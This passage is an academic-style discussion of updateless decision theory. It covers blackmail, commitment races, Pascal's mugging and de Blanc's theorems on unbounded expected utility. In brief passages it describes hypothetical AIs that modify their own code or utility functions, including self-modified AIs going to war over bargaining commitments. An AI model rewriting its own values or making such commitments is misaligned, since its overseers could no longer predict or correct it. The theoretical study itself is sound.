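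David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending that people manage the news they receive instead of improving their circumstances. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but argue that his example, Newcomb's problem, does not prove the point, because functional decision theory and Meacham's theory also recommend one-boxing. In XOR blackmail, however, evidential decision theory recommends paying, while functional decision theory recommends refusing.

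In the termite case, a policy of refusing saves the homeowner the predictor's fee but does not protect her house, because the predictor did not bring the termites and cannot remove them. In counterfactual blackmail, the policy can prevent the harm, because the researcher with the virus causes it himself and would not do so if he expected a refusal. A causal decision theorist therefore ignores the letter about termites but pays the researcher, while an updateless agent refuses both.

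### How much harm a refuser should risk

Real threateners differ in how much they consider a target's policy. In a simple model, each threatener demands c and threatens harm D. With probability r, the agent meets a responsive threatener, who threatens her only if her policy is to pay. With probability u, she meets an unresponsive one, who threatens her whatever her policy is and carries out the threat with probability q if she refuses.

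If her policy is to pay, both kinds of threatener collect, so her expected loss is c(r + u). If her policy is to refuse, only unresponsive threateners approach her, and her expected loss is uqD. Refusing is therefore better when

c(r + u) > uqD.

To illustrate, let c = 100, r = 0.1, u = 0.001 and q = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and they make responsive threateners 100 times as common as unresponsive ones. Refusing is better as long as D is below 20,200.

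| Threatened harm D | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 5 | Refuse |
| 20,200 | 10.1 | 10.1 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 10.1 | 50 | Pay |

The threshold would be much lower if the agent decided only after receiving a threat. An agent who refuses on principle knows that anyone who threatens her is unresponsive. Her expected loss is then 0.5 × D if she refuses and 100 if she pays, so by this comparison she should pay whenever D is above 200. The policy threshold is 101 times as high because an agent who pays faces 101 threats for every one that a refuser faces.

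When the threatened harm is between 200 and 20,200, the updateless agent refuses to pay, even though she would lose less on average by paying once the threat has arrived. If the harm is 10,000, for example, refusing at that point loses her an expected 4,900 more than paying. This happens with a probability of 0.001, so it adds 4.9 to the expected loss from her policy. In return, the policy saves her the 10 that responsive threateners would have taken from her on average.

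The model depends on several assumptions:

- Responsive threateners always read the agent's policy correctly.
- She cannot tell the two kinds of threatener apart.
- She meets at most one threatener, and paying him ends the matter.
- Every threatener makes the same demand and threatens the same harm.
- She measures all the losses in units of utility.

The threshold depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If responsive threateners mistake 1% of refusers for payers, and then carry out their threats as often as unresponsive ones do, the probability that a refuser faces a threat doubles to 0.002 and the threshold falls to 10,100. If people who pay once face further demands, paying costs more and the threshold rises. An agent who could tell the two kinds of threatener apart would do best to refuse responsive ones and to pay unresponsive ones whenever qD exceeded c. But responsive threateners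 would then have a reason to pretend to be unresponsive.

The condition can be rewritten as u / (r + u) < c / (qD), where the left side is the proportion of threateners who ignore the agent's policy. With a threatened harm of 10,000, refusing is better only if that proportion is below 2%. The agent has to estimate the proportion from her prior, so she also faces the problem of deciding when a prior is fixed. If the proportion is above zero, refusing stops being better once the threatened harm reaches some finite size, and a mugger can always threaten more than that.

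Schwarz's alternative, changing what a causal decision theorist wants, also works against blackmail. With enough pride, she would rather have both herself and the blackmailer suffer than submit. For a threatened harm of 10,000, she would have to value defiance at more than 4,900. But the same pride would make her refuse even if all threateners were unresponsive and refusing gave her no protection, whereas an updateless agent with an accurate prior would pay. A designer who knew what proportion of threateners was responsive could adjust the agent's pride to match, but UDT already accounts for that proportion in its calculation.

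### Threats, offers and hard bargains

The model does not support a rule as simple as "never give in to threats", and that rule works only if people know what counts as a threat. For example, a baker withholds bread from anyone who does not pay, so someone who refused every demand of the form "pay, or else" could not buy bread.

A threat could be defined as a proposal that would leave the target worse off than if she had never met the speaker. It could also be defined as a proposal to do something that would also harm the speaker, so he would have no reason to do it except to influence the target. The table compares both definitions with the question that matters to UDT, which is whether the target would do better if the speaker expected her to refuse.

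| Demand | Worse off than if they had never met? | Costly for the speaker to carry out? | Better off if he expects a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher wants $100 million to stop his virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A baker charges every customer $3 for a loaf | No | No | No |
| A car seller who would accept $6,000 insists on $10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man wants $1,000 to keep a ruinous secret that a newspaper would buy for $500 | Yes | No | No |

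Suppose an agent refuses only demands that would leave her worse off than if she had never met the speaker. She pays $10,000 for a car she could have bought for $6,000. She also refuses the man with the secret, who then sells it to the newspaper. He is a blackmailer in the ordinary sense, but her policy of refusing does not deter him because he has another buyer.

The definition based on cost to the speaker gives the right advice in all four cases, but it fails in others. Imagine a vandal who enjoys breaking windows and charges householders to leave theirs alone. He can visit only one street each night, and he goes where people pay because he prefers money to breaking windows. He loses nothing by breaking a window, so by this definition he makes no threat. Yet if everyone on a street refuses to pay, he will stay away.

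The answer to the question in the last column always identifies the better policy, because the question restates the comparison that UDT makes. For the same reason, the question cannot serve as a simple rule. To answer it, the agent has to work out what the speaker would have done if he had expected a refusal, and this is part of what Dai's mathematical intuition is supposed to supply.

UDT can recommend refusing an offer without classifying it as a threat. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky notes that such theories resist simple forms of blackmail and refuse bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. An offer of $1 out of $10 would leave the second player better off than if she had never played. But if the proposer can predict her policy and will offer whatever she insists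 on, she does better with a policy of refusing anything below $5.

The proposer can use the same reasoning. If he commits to offering $1 whatever her policy is, and she learns of this before she chooses one, her best policy is to accept the dollar. Each player therefore gains by committing first, so that the other has to adapt.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what can happen when both sides try this. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone she expects to give in without retaliating, and will herself give in to a credible threat unless she cares enough about her reputation. When two such agents meet, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

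The game of Chicken shows the danger. Suppose that if one driver swerves and the other keeps going, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If both keep going, they crash and lose 10 each. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it will win, because the other driver would rather lose 1 than 10. If both throw out their wheels before either has looked, they crash.

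Suppose a driver assigns probability x to the other committing without looking, and that both swerve if neither commits. If she commits, her expected payoff is (1 − x) − 10x, or 1 − 11x. If she waits to see what the other does, it is −x. Committing is therefore better if x is below 10%. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit blindly, both throw out their wheels and crash. Each maximises expected utility given her beliefs, but badly underestimates the chance that the other driver, who reasons just as she does, will commit.

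Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when she commits, not necessarily on clock time. A driver whose opponent can predict her may influence him before they meet, but she loses this influence if she works out what he will do and adapts to it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. An agent who wants the advantage of committing first has a reason to become updateless before she has thought much about game theory. He acknowledges that she also has a reason to learn more first, but argues that pressure from other agents will make her commit sooner than she otherwise should.

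Even commitments to be fair can conflict. Suppose two heirs, Ann and Ben, can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it and otherwise get nothing. The will allows Ben to keep at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most that each could receive, which is $100 for Ann and $50 for Ben, so Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and Ben to the Nash division, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they both get nothing. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences that have modified themselves to punish bullies, one using each of these standards, and that go to war when they meet years later.

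Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. He considers the objection that costly fights are rare among people today, but replies that an artificial agent could make devastating commitments more easily than a person can, by changing its own code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally claimed that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought his method might stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

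### What an updateless agent gives up by learning

Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that these races result from a basic trade-off. An agent who lets her actions depend on what she learns can respond better to her circumstances, but other agents can then influence her through what she learns. If a driver's policy is to swerve once she sees that her opponent has committed to going straight, she avoids a crash but rewards him for committing. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, she gives him no reason to commit, but she will crash if he already has.

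Soto argues that she can't replace updatelessness by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If her method of deciding depends on all the information, others can still exploit that dependence. If the method ignores some of it, she is already being updateless about that part.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise this as updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent should never need to avoid information, because learning is just responding to it as her past self would have wanted. The exception is when another agent punishes her for having learned something and ends up worse off for doing so. He argued that updateless thinking prevents information from harming her, since learning does not bring her into conflict with her past self or the selves she might have been.

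Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and can choose a policy that makes full use of what she learns. But he argued that she has to decide in advance which information should affect her actions, and that no rule for doing so works for every prior. Two agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that lead to conflict. Yudkowsky's reply shows that the driver can safely look at her opponent's car, but her prior must still determine whether she should swerve if she sees that he has no steering wheel.

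Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an agent becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Soto thought bargaining is more like playing a copy, since more intelligent agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take a larger share.

One commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on their observations. An agent would then never judge that thinking had put her at a disadvantage, so she would have no reason to commit before thinking. She would still pay Omega after losing an ordinary coin toss, but not if Omega had used a digit of pi that she had calculated instead of a coin. The commenter was willing to accept the resulting loss. Soto replied that the boundary between calculation and observation is not sharp, and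 that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they calculate.

Safe Pareto improvements are a partial remedy. They change how a conflict plays out so that every party ends up at least as well off as it would have been, however the original conflict would have ended. For example, the two drivers could fit their cars with devices that stop the cars just before a collision and impose a penalty worth 5 on each driver. If both drivers still make the choices they would have made without the devices, the only difference is that each loses 5 instead of 10 when both keep going.

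That condition is hard to meet, because a less harmful collision makes committing more attractive. With a penalty of 5, a driver does better by committing blindly whenever x is below 20%, rather than 10%. The improvement is safe only if both drivers keep choosing as if they could really crash. Even if they agree on the devices, they still have to settle who swerves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

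## Pascal's mugger against an agent that selects policies

In forum discussions of Pascal's mugging, people often argue that the puzzle disappears once an agent chooses a policy instead of a single act. Muggers look for people who pay, so an agent whose policy is to pay will meet many more of them than one that refuses. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* made this point. It also fits Bostrom's later *Pascal's mugging*, in which the mugger claims magical powers only after he recognises Pascal, whom he knows by reputation as a committed maximiser of expected utility.

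### The cost of a policy of paying

Suppose an agent can either pay c to anyone who claims to control a payoff of N, or refuse everyone. If she pays, she expects a muggers to approach her over her lifetime, almost all of them frauds. Let h be the probability that one of them is genuine and that her policy of paying brings about the payoff (or, if he makes a threat, averts the harm). Frauds get nothing from an agent who refuses. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying is therefore worth hN − ca, and it is the better policy when

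hN > ca.

As an example with invented numbers, let c = $5, a = 1,000 and h = 10^−20, and let N be measured in units that each matter to her as much as one dollar.

| Claimed payoff N | Expected gain from paying, hN | Expected payments, ca | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $1 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| 10^23 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| 5 × 10^23 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Equal |
| 10^26 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Pay |
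| 10^100 | $10^80 | $5,000 | Pay |

Choosing a policy gives an updateless agent some protection, because she turns down some offers that she would accept if she considered only the mugger in front of her. Suppose that a refuser expects to meet one mugger in her life, a payer expects to meet 1,000, and genuine muggers approach people whatever their policy. When a mugger approaches a refuser, the probability that he is genuine is 10^−20. If she decided only then, she would compare $5 with 10^−20 × N and pay once N passed 5 × 10^20. The policy threshold is 1,000 times higher, because a payer pays 1,000 muggers but meets no more genuine ones than a refuser does. But a mugger whom she turns down at 10^23 can still raise N above that threshold.

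Even this protection depends on the extra muggers being less honest than the ones who would have come anyway. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who maximise expected utility. Pascal agrees to bind himself in advance to whatever plan looks best today, but he finds that this changes nothing. For each way a mugger might look, he already has a probability p that such a mugger is honest. His wallet is worth one happy day, so if a mugger offers u days and p × u is more than 1, the best plan is to accept. When Arnauld warns him that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, Pascal looks forward to another bargain. The next mugger will not look exactly the same, so p may be 10^−12 or 10^−20 instead of 10^−16, but Pascal's plan already covers every case. If the extra muggers are on average no less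 honest than the rest, h is roughly a times the average value of p, so the number of muggers, a, cancels out of the condition hN > ca.

Arnauld then notes that Pascal may misjudge such tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers are honest with probability 10^−16 and half with probability 10^−20, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. The average probability is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's guess and promises enough days to make the offer look 50% better than keeping the wallet. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are worth 0.75 of a day in expectation, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500, so he should plan to accept. Pascal should therefore plan to accept offers only from the muggers he considers less likely to be honest. Russell also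 considers more realistic patterns of error. These change how much Pascal should raise or lower his estimates, but always by a finite factor, so some offers remain large enough to accept.

### Why deterrence runs out

A payer might attract far more than 1,000 muggers. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that once people learned she pays, no acceptable outcomes would be left. But her losses to frauds cannot exceed what she owns. If she owns $1 million and can still pay the genuine mugger when he arrives, paying is the better policy once N passes 10^26. If she owns $1,000 trillion, the threshold is 10^35. A mugger can exceed both thresholds by claiming 3↑↑4, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

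But an agent whom frauds have already bankrupted cannot pay the genuine mugger. Suppose she has wealth W, enough for W/c payments, and the genuine mugger is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. The probability that she still has money when he arrives is W/(ca), so her expected gain is hN × W/(ca), and she loses W. Paying is better when hN exceeds ca, the same condition as before, so a longer queue does raise the threshold for N. The queue cannot grow forever, though. One mugger every second for a hundred years makes about 3.2 billion muggers, which raises the threshold to about 1.6 × 10^30.

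Neither the agent's wealth nor the length of the queue grows with the number the muggers name, because they can name a larger one without spending anything. Deterrence would protect her against every offer only if a grew at least in proportion to N, or if h fell at least as fast as 1/N, which would depend on her prior.

### Promises and threats

In the argument from deterrence, the mugger is a blackmailer. Yudkowsky's original stranger makes a threat, but in *Pascal's Muggle* the stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The table shows how a policy of refusing works differently against these two strangers, assuming they have the power they claim and keep their word.

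| What the genuine stranger does | Result for a payer | Result for a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Promises N to anyone who pays | Gains N, loses c | Gains nothing |
| Promises N, but approaches only people who would pay | Gains N, loses c | Gains nothing |
| Threatens everyone with N | Loses c | Loses N |
| Threatens only people who would pay | Loses c | Loses nothing |

If the stranger makes a promise, an agent who refuses forgoes N, whether or not he took her policy into account. Refusing protects her only from responsive threateners. Suppose that all but one in a million genuine threateners are responsive. Only the unresponsive ones would harm a refuser, so the probability that paying averts the harm falls from 10^−20 to 10^−26, and the threshold for paying rises to 5 × 10^29. This is a much better result for deterrence, but a mugger can still name a number above the threshold.

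A stronger argument for refusing threats is that a policy of paying may make the enormous harm more likely. The policy attracts genuine threateners as well as frauds, and a payer who has given her last five dollars to a fraud has nothing left for a threatener who means it. The commenter who first raised the deterrence argument also thought heeding such threats would interfere with responding to a real one.

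Let v be the probability that she meets an unresponsive genuine threatener, r the probability that paying attracts a responsive one, and e the probability that a payer suffers the harm anyway, because she has run out of money or the threatener breaks his word. The expected loss is vN under a policy of refusing and ca + e(v + r)N under a policy of paying. If e(v + r) is at least v, refusing is better however large N is.

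With v = 10^−26 and r = 10^−20, this happens if e is above about one in a million. If payers suffer the harm once in a thousand cases, paying raises its probability from 10^−26 to about 10^−23, and a bigger threat only strengthens the case for refusing. But if payers suffer it once in ten million cases, paying becomes the better policy when N passes about 5.6 × 10^29. So an updateless agent can have a good reason to refuse every such threat, but only if her prior gives the right ratio between probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. The argument does not help her with promises, because attracting more genuine benefactors doesn't harm her.

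*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also treats the mugging as a threat. In its example, an artificial general intelligence that wants only to maximise paperclips meets someone who claims to control an infinite universe. He threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine gives him a tiny amount of resources. A 10^−12 probability that he means it could be enough to make the machine comply. The paper suggests that the machine might therefore change its utility function so that giving in would no longer maximise its utility.

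But judged by the machine's original values, this change is equivalent to adopting a policy of refusing. It saves paperclips if it deters threateners, but may lose an enormous number if a threatener ignores the policy. The machine would therefore have to do the same calculation before deciding whether to change itself. If it expected strangers to promise paperclips instead of threatening them, its original values would give it a reason not to become indifferent to such offers.

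### Keeping the money for a likelier mugger

Even an agent who takes enormous payoffs seriously has a reason to be careful with her money, because she cannot give the same money to two muggers. Suppose she has only $5 and expects to meet two muggers, each claiming N = 10^30. If the first is genuine with probability 10^−23 and the second with probability 10^−22, paying the first has an expected value of $10 million and paying the second has an expected value of $100 million, so she should refuse the first and wait for the second.

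She could also ask for evidence. Somebody who can create and destroy populations should easily be able to perform a small miracle, which a fraud could not do. Suppose 99% of genuine muggers would perform one on request. A policy of paying only after a miracle then secures almost all of the expected gain and costs almost nothing. Also paying muggers who perform no miracle would add only the 1% of genuine muggers who refuse, so with the earlier figures it would be worthwhile only if N exceeded about 5 × 10^25.

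This is sensible advice about which muggers to pay, but it doesn't explain why she should ever spend the money on ordinary things. A $5 dinner has a modest value that does not grow with N, so she walks away from the mugger in the alley and puts the money into whichever long shot has the highest expected payoff. The argument also fails when she has no better long shot to save for, as when she is dying with $5 in her pocket and expects no more visitors.

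One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that societies which spent too much on preventing unlikely disasters, such as divine wrath, fell to famine or to neighbours who planned less far ahead. That is a good reason to limit such spending if famine is at least as bad as the expected harm from divine wrath. In Pascal's mugging, N is so large that the expected harm from ignoring the unlikely disaster is far greater than the harm from famine.

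### Why would the mugger keep his word?

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. The mugger's promise is cheap talk. Once he has the money, a self-interested mugger will keep it and do nothing. An agent who reasons backwards from this last step refuses, however much he promises. A threat has a similar weakness, because killing people after a refusal won't get the mugger his five dollars.

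But this reasoning applies only if the mugger is self-interested, and the agent cannot be certain that he is. He might keep promises on principle. He might also believe that she can read his character, in which case he has the same reason to be reliable as Parfit's hitchhiker. Unless she assigns zero prior probability to all such possibilities, h stays above zero.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use Bayes' theorem to make a related point. Somebody with vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. Hearing his story should therefore not make Pascal more likely to believe it, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest. For example, suppose the prior probability that the mugger has the powers is 10^−20, and that people with such powers are a million times less likely than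 ordinary people to ask for Pascal's wallet in this way. His request then lowers the probability to about 10^−26. That raises the threshold by a factor of a million, but again the mugger can name a larger number.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that even a mugger with real powers would exaggerate them so that he could ask for more money, so the agent learns nothing from the number he names. Another answered that she could be almost certain he was lying and still face an enormous expected harm. If he threatens a harm of size N and the chance that he is telling the truth is one in √N, the expected harm is √N. For a threat of 10^60, the chance is 10^−30 and the expected harm is 10^30.

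### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's main reply is that refusing the mugger might bring Pascal a huge reward. Their version is also a dialogue, in which Pascal tries several ways of assigning probabilities to the mugger's promises and cannot justify any that would let him keep his wallet. A stranger then points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. If this is as likely as the mugger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel and Pascal should keep his wallet.

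The stranger's argument resembles the standard objection to Pascal's wager, with rival muggers in place of rival gods. Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when an agent has included it in her calculation. On their account, the mugger tricks her by making remote rewards for paying salient, but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. An agent may discount a newly salient possibility if she finds one she had overlooked that exactly offsets it. If the mugger introduces a series of possibilities, the agent needs to be able to pair each one with an opposite possibility of equal weight.

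Hiller and Hasan do not think people should ignore small probabilities in general. If the mugger might knock Pascal out, the chance that he does it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny. But Pascal lowers all of those chances by stepping back, and no overlooked chances make stepping back equally dangerous. The same holds for a driver who slightly increases the risk of climate damage. Her drive might conceivably make the world better, but it is more likely to make it worse.

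The difficulty is that the possibilities have to balance exactly. Suppose the probability of receiving N is 10^−20 if the agent pays, and lower by one part in a billion if she refuses. Paying then raises the probability by only h = 10^−29, but with a = 1,000 and c = $5, paying is still the better policy once N exceeds 5 × 10^32. Yudkowsky had already made this objection to commenters on his original post, asking what would happen if an artificial intelligence calculated all the probabilities without trying to make them equal.

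Another commenter objected that the difference might have the opposite sign, so that paying made the deaths more likely. Yudkowsky replied that this would cause the same problem. An agent who believed this would refuse the mugger because of a tiny difference between two far-fetched possibilities, and she would also go to absurd lengths to avoid accidentally handing money to a stranger.

Much depends on whether the mugger's words are any evidence about which action leads to the deaths. In the same discussion, somebody compared his threat to the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP causes terrible suffering in a world outside this one. Nobody avoids typing those letters, since typing them might just as easily prevent suffering. Others replied that the mugger, unlike the keyboard, has said which action leads to the deaths, and that people do what they say they will more often than chance would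 predict. Even very weak evidence of this kind stops the two possibilities from cancelling exactly.

Hiller and Hasan accept that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but they argue that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to assign more total expected value to the rewards for paying than to the rewards for refusing. They allow that if the totals did differ, perhaps he should take the offer. Their reply works for someone who can reasonably treat the two totals as equal when she has no reason to favour either. An updateless agent of the kind Dai described has to calculate an expected value for each policy, so she can rely on this reply only if her prior makes those values equal.

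### A coin the agent has already lost

The replies so far apply to updateful agents as well as updateless ones, but a different kind of mugger has an advantage specifically against an updateless agent. A stranger asks her for $5 and promises nothing in return. He says he tossed a fair coin this morning and she lost. He says that if she had won, he would have used his magical powers to give her a payoff of N, but only if she was the kind of person who would hand over $5 after losing.

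An updateful agent can ignore the mugger, however large N is. If she believes that she lost the coin toss, nothing she does now can win her the prize. If she doesn't believe him about the coin, she still has no reason to pay, because he is not offering her anything.

An updateless agent still counts the branch in which she won, as she does in counterfactual mugging. Suppose her prior gives a probability of h to meeting a stranger who really plays this game, can predict her, and has the powers he claims. If a policy of paying also attracts a frauds with the same story, it is worth about

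½hN − ca,

ignoring the $5 she would pay the genuine stranger on losing. With the earlier figures, paying is the better policy once N passes 10^24, twice the threshold for an ordinary promise. Nesov's Omega was completely honest by stipulation, but when N is large enough, the agent pays even if she is almost certain that the stranger is lying.

The story is also unusually hard to check. When a mugger promises a reward tomorrow and nothing arrives, the agent learns something about muggers, and her policy can take that into account. The stranger whose coin toss she lost has told her to expect nothing. Honest strangers and frauds act the same after she loses, so even the best policy cannot tell them apart by what they do. She could ask for a small miracle, but a more brazen stranger could admit that he has no powers and say that if the universe had turned out differently, a being with such powers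 would have existed and would have rewarded her for paying him here. Her calculation still includes that magical universe after she sees that this one has no magic.

An updateful agent can also have a reason to pay the stranger. If he predicts people by simulating them, she may be the simulation, and her choice may decide whether a real person wins N. If she cares about that person and assigns this possibility a probability of s, she has a reason to pay whenever sN exceeds $5. She can ignore the stranger at every N only if she is certain that she is not such a simulation or does not care what happens to the real person. An updateless agent has a reason to pay even if she is certain that she is not a simulation.

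Demski's Lizard World raises the same problem without a mugger, since the agent acts on rewards in a world that she knows she does not inhabit. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked why this is a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might never eat apples because she thinks God will probably reward her for it after death. Demski agreed that a broad prior exposes updateful agents to such hypotheses too, but thought that UDT "has it significantly worse". Part of the reason is that an updateful agent can drop Lizard World as soon as she sees that she is on Earth, whereas an updateless one cannot, though neither can rule out a reward after death by observation.

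Another commenter gave the many-muggers reply, that lizard worlds rewarding a policy would affect the agent's choice only if they outweighed the opposite worlds that punish it. Demski admitted overstating how often the problem would arise, but did not expect everything to cancel. Demski thought that an agent with a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind would probably still be influenced, in many situations, more by imaginary alternatives than by what she knew about her own branch.

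Demski also asked whether an agent could eventually ignore branches that have too much influence over her behaviour elsewhere. Such branches would be "greedy", like utility monsters, imaginary beings who benefit so much from everything they receive that maximising total utility means giving them everything. An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that limiting this influence in the prior amounts to telling people to be delusional, unless someone can explain why reality limits it too. Demski conceded, at least for now, that reality does not forbid Lizard Worlds. With such a rule, an agent could ignore the stranger with the lost coin. But Omega's offer of $10,000 also comes from a branch that she has ruled out, so if she still wanted to pay Omega, she would need to decide how much influence a branch may have before she ignores it.

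## Whether policies have expected utilities when payoffs are unbounded

The calculations for Pascal's mugger compare one claimed payoff, N, with the cost of paying. But an updateless agent calculates a policy's expected utility by summing over every world she considers possible, and that sum can be undefined even if no mugger ever approaches her.

### Totals that are infinite or depend on order

Suppose that for every positive whole number k there is one possible world whose shortest description takes k bits, and that the agent gives it a weight of 2^−k. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If a policy of paying yields 3^k in the k-bit world, that world contributes 2^−k × 3^k, or (3/2)^k, to the policy's expected utility. The total grows without limit as more worlds are included, from about 170 for the first ten worlds to about 9,973 for the first twenty and about 1.2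 × 10^18 for the first hundred.

Unbounded payoffs do not always cause this. If paying yielded 1.5^k instead, the contributions would be (3/4)^k, which add up to 3. But a payoff with a k-bit description, such as the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3, can be far larger than 3^k.

If we add a second series of worlds, each taking ten more bits to describe than its counterpart in the first, in which refusing yields 3^k, their weights are 1,024 times smaller, but the total for refusing is still infinite. Both policies then have infinite totals, so the agent can't use the totals to tell which policy is better. Subtracting the mugger's $5, or even a lifetime of misery, from one of the totals leaves it infinite.

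If there are also enormous losses, the total may depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* discusses the Pasadena game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. The chance of n tosses is 2^−n, so the contributions to expected utility are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Each of the following orders eventually includes every term.

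| Repeating order of addition | Total |
|---|---|
| One gain, one loss | 0.69 |
| One gain, four losses | 0 |
| One gain, sixteen losses | −0.69 |

The gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses, so the sum can come to any total, depending on the order of its terms. Meacham therefore counts a sum as an expected utility only if it comes to the same total in every order.

Possible worlds have no natural order, unlike coin tosses. Dai's list of world-programs, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, could start with any of them. Listing shorter programs first does not give a unique order, because a program's length depends on the programming language. An agent who added up the terms in the order listed might pay the mugger under one numbering of the worlds and refuse under another.

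### De Blanc's theorems

The payoff of 3^k was chosen to make the sum diverge, so an agent might hope that her own values are better behaved. Peter de Blanc proved that, under broad conditions, they are not. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, the environment returns an output, and she has so far tried finitely many inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

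- She gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Some computable function sets a positive lower limit on each of those probabilities. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Her utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the series for the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. A computable utility function can serve as its own lower limit in the third condition, so its expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded.

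The proof uses a close relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to calculate:

1. Choose an untried input and list all possible programs. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on that input, ignoring those that never finish. For every computable function f, B(j) is greater than f(j) for infinitely many j.
2. Take the program that produced the record B(j) and build a hypothesis around it. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed. On any new input, it runs the record-holding program and then searches for an output whose utility is at least B(j) in size.
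3. The second condition keeps the probability of this hypothesis above a computable limit. One divided by the probability is therefore less than some computable function of j.
4. B(j) exceeds that function infinitely often. Each time it does, the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1 in size, and a series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

This version evaluates single inputs, but UDT evaluates policies. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies for an agent who acts and perceives repeatedly. Utility now depends on the infinite sequence of her perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable lower limit. Her utility function must be "computably unbounded from above", meaning that for any level of utility, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions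 that guarantees her at least that much. Every computable utility function with no upper bound meets this condition.

If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or positive infinity. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either undefined or negative infinity. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined.

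Evaluating policies instead of individual actions does not help, because the environments in this proof ignore what the agent does. Each one gives her a fixed series of perceptions that is worth an enormous amount to her. Every policy therefore receives the same enormous payoffs, and the expected utility sum diverges for all of them. The theorem holds at every step, including the first, so an updateless agent faces the problem before she observes anything, and an updateful agent faces it after any finite number of observations.

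The theorem does not apply to UDT as Dai stated it, because it assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, while Dai's utility function ranks execution histories. De Blanc called this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it treats a person as caring about her perception of her family and not about her family. He thought the argument might extend to other utility functions but did not prove it. It seems likely to extend to an agent who values happy lives without limit, since a short program can calculate a record-breaking number and then simulate that many happy lives, whatever the agent does.

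An agent who treats her weights as degrees of caring could try to avoid the result by caring very little about worlds with very large payoffs. But her weights would have to break the condition on lower limits, which means that for any computable positive function, however fast it shrinks, some of her weights would have to fall below it. Leverage penalties are one attempt to justify very low weights for worlds in which she can affect enormous numbers of people.

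De Blanc also pointed out that an uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. Suppose an agent values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that generates it. If there is one k-bit world for each k, with probability 2^−k, the agent's expected utility is the sum of k × 2^−k, which is 2. Few people have values like this. His other suggestions were to leave some computable environments out of the prior or, most simply, to use a bounded utility function.

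### Preferences without sums

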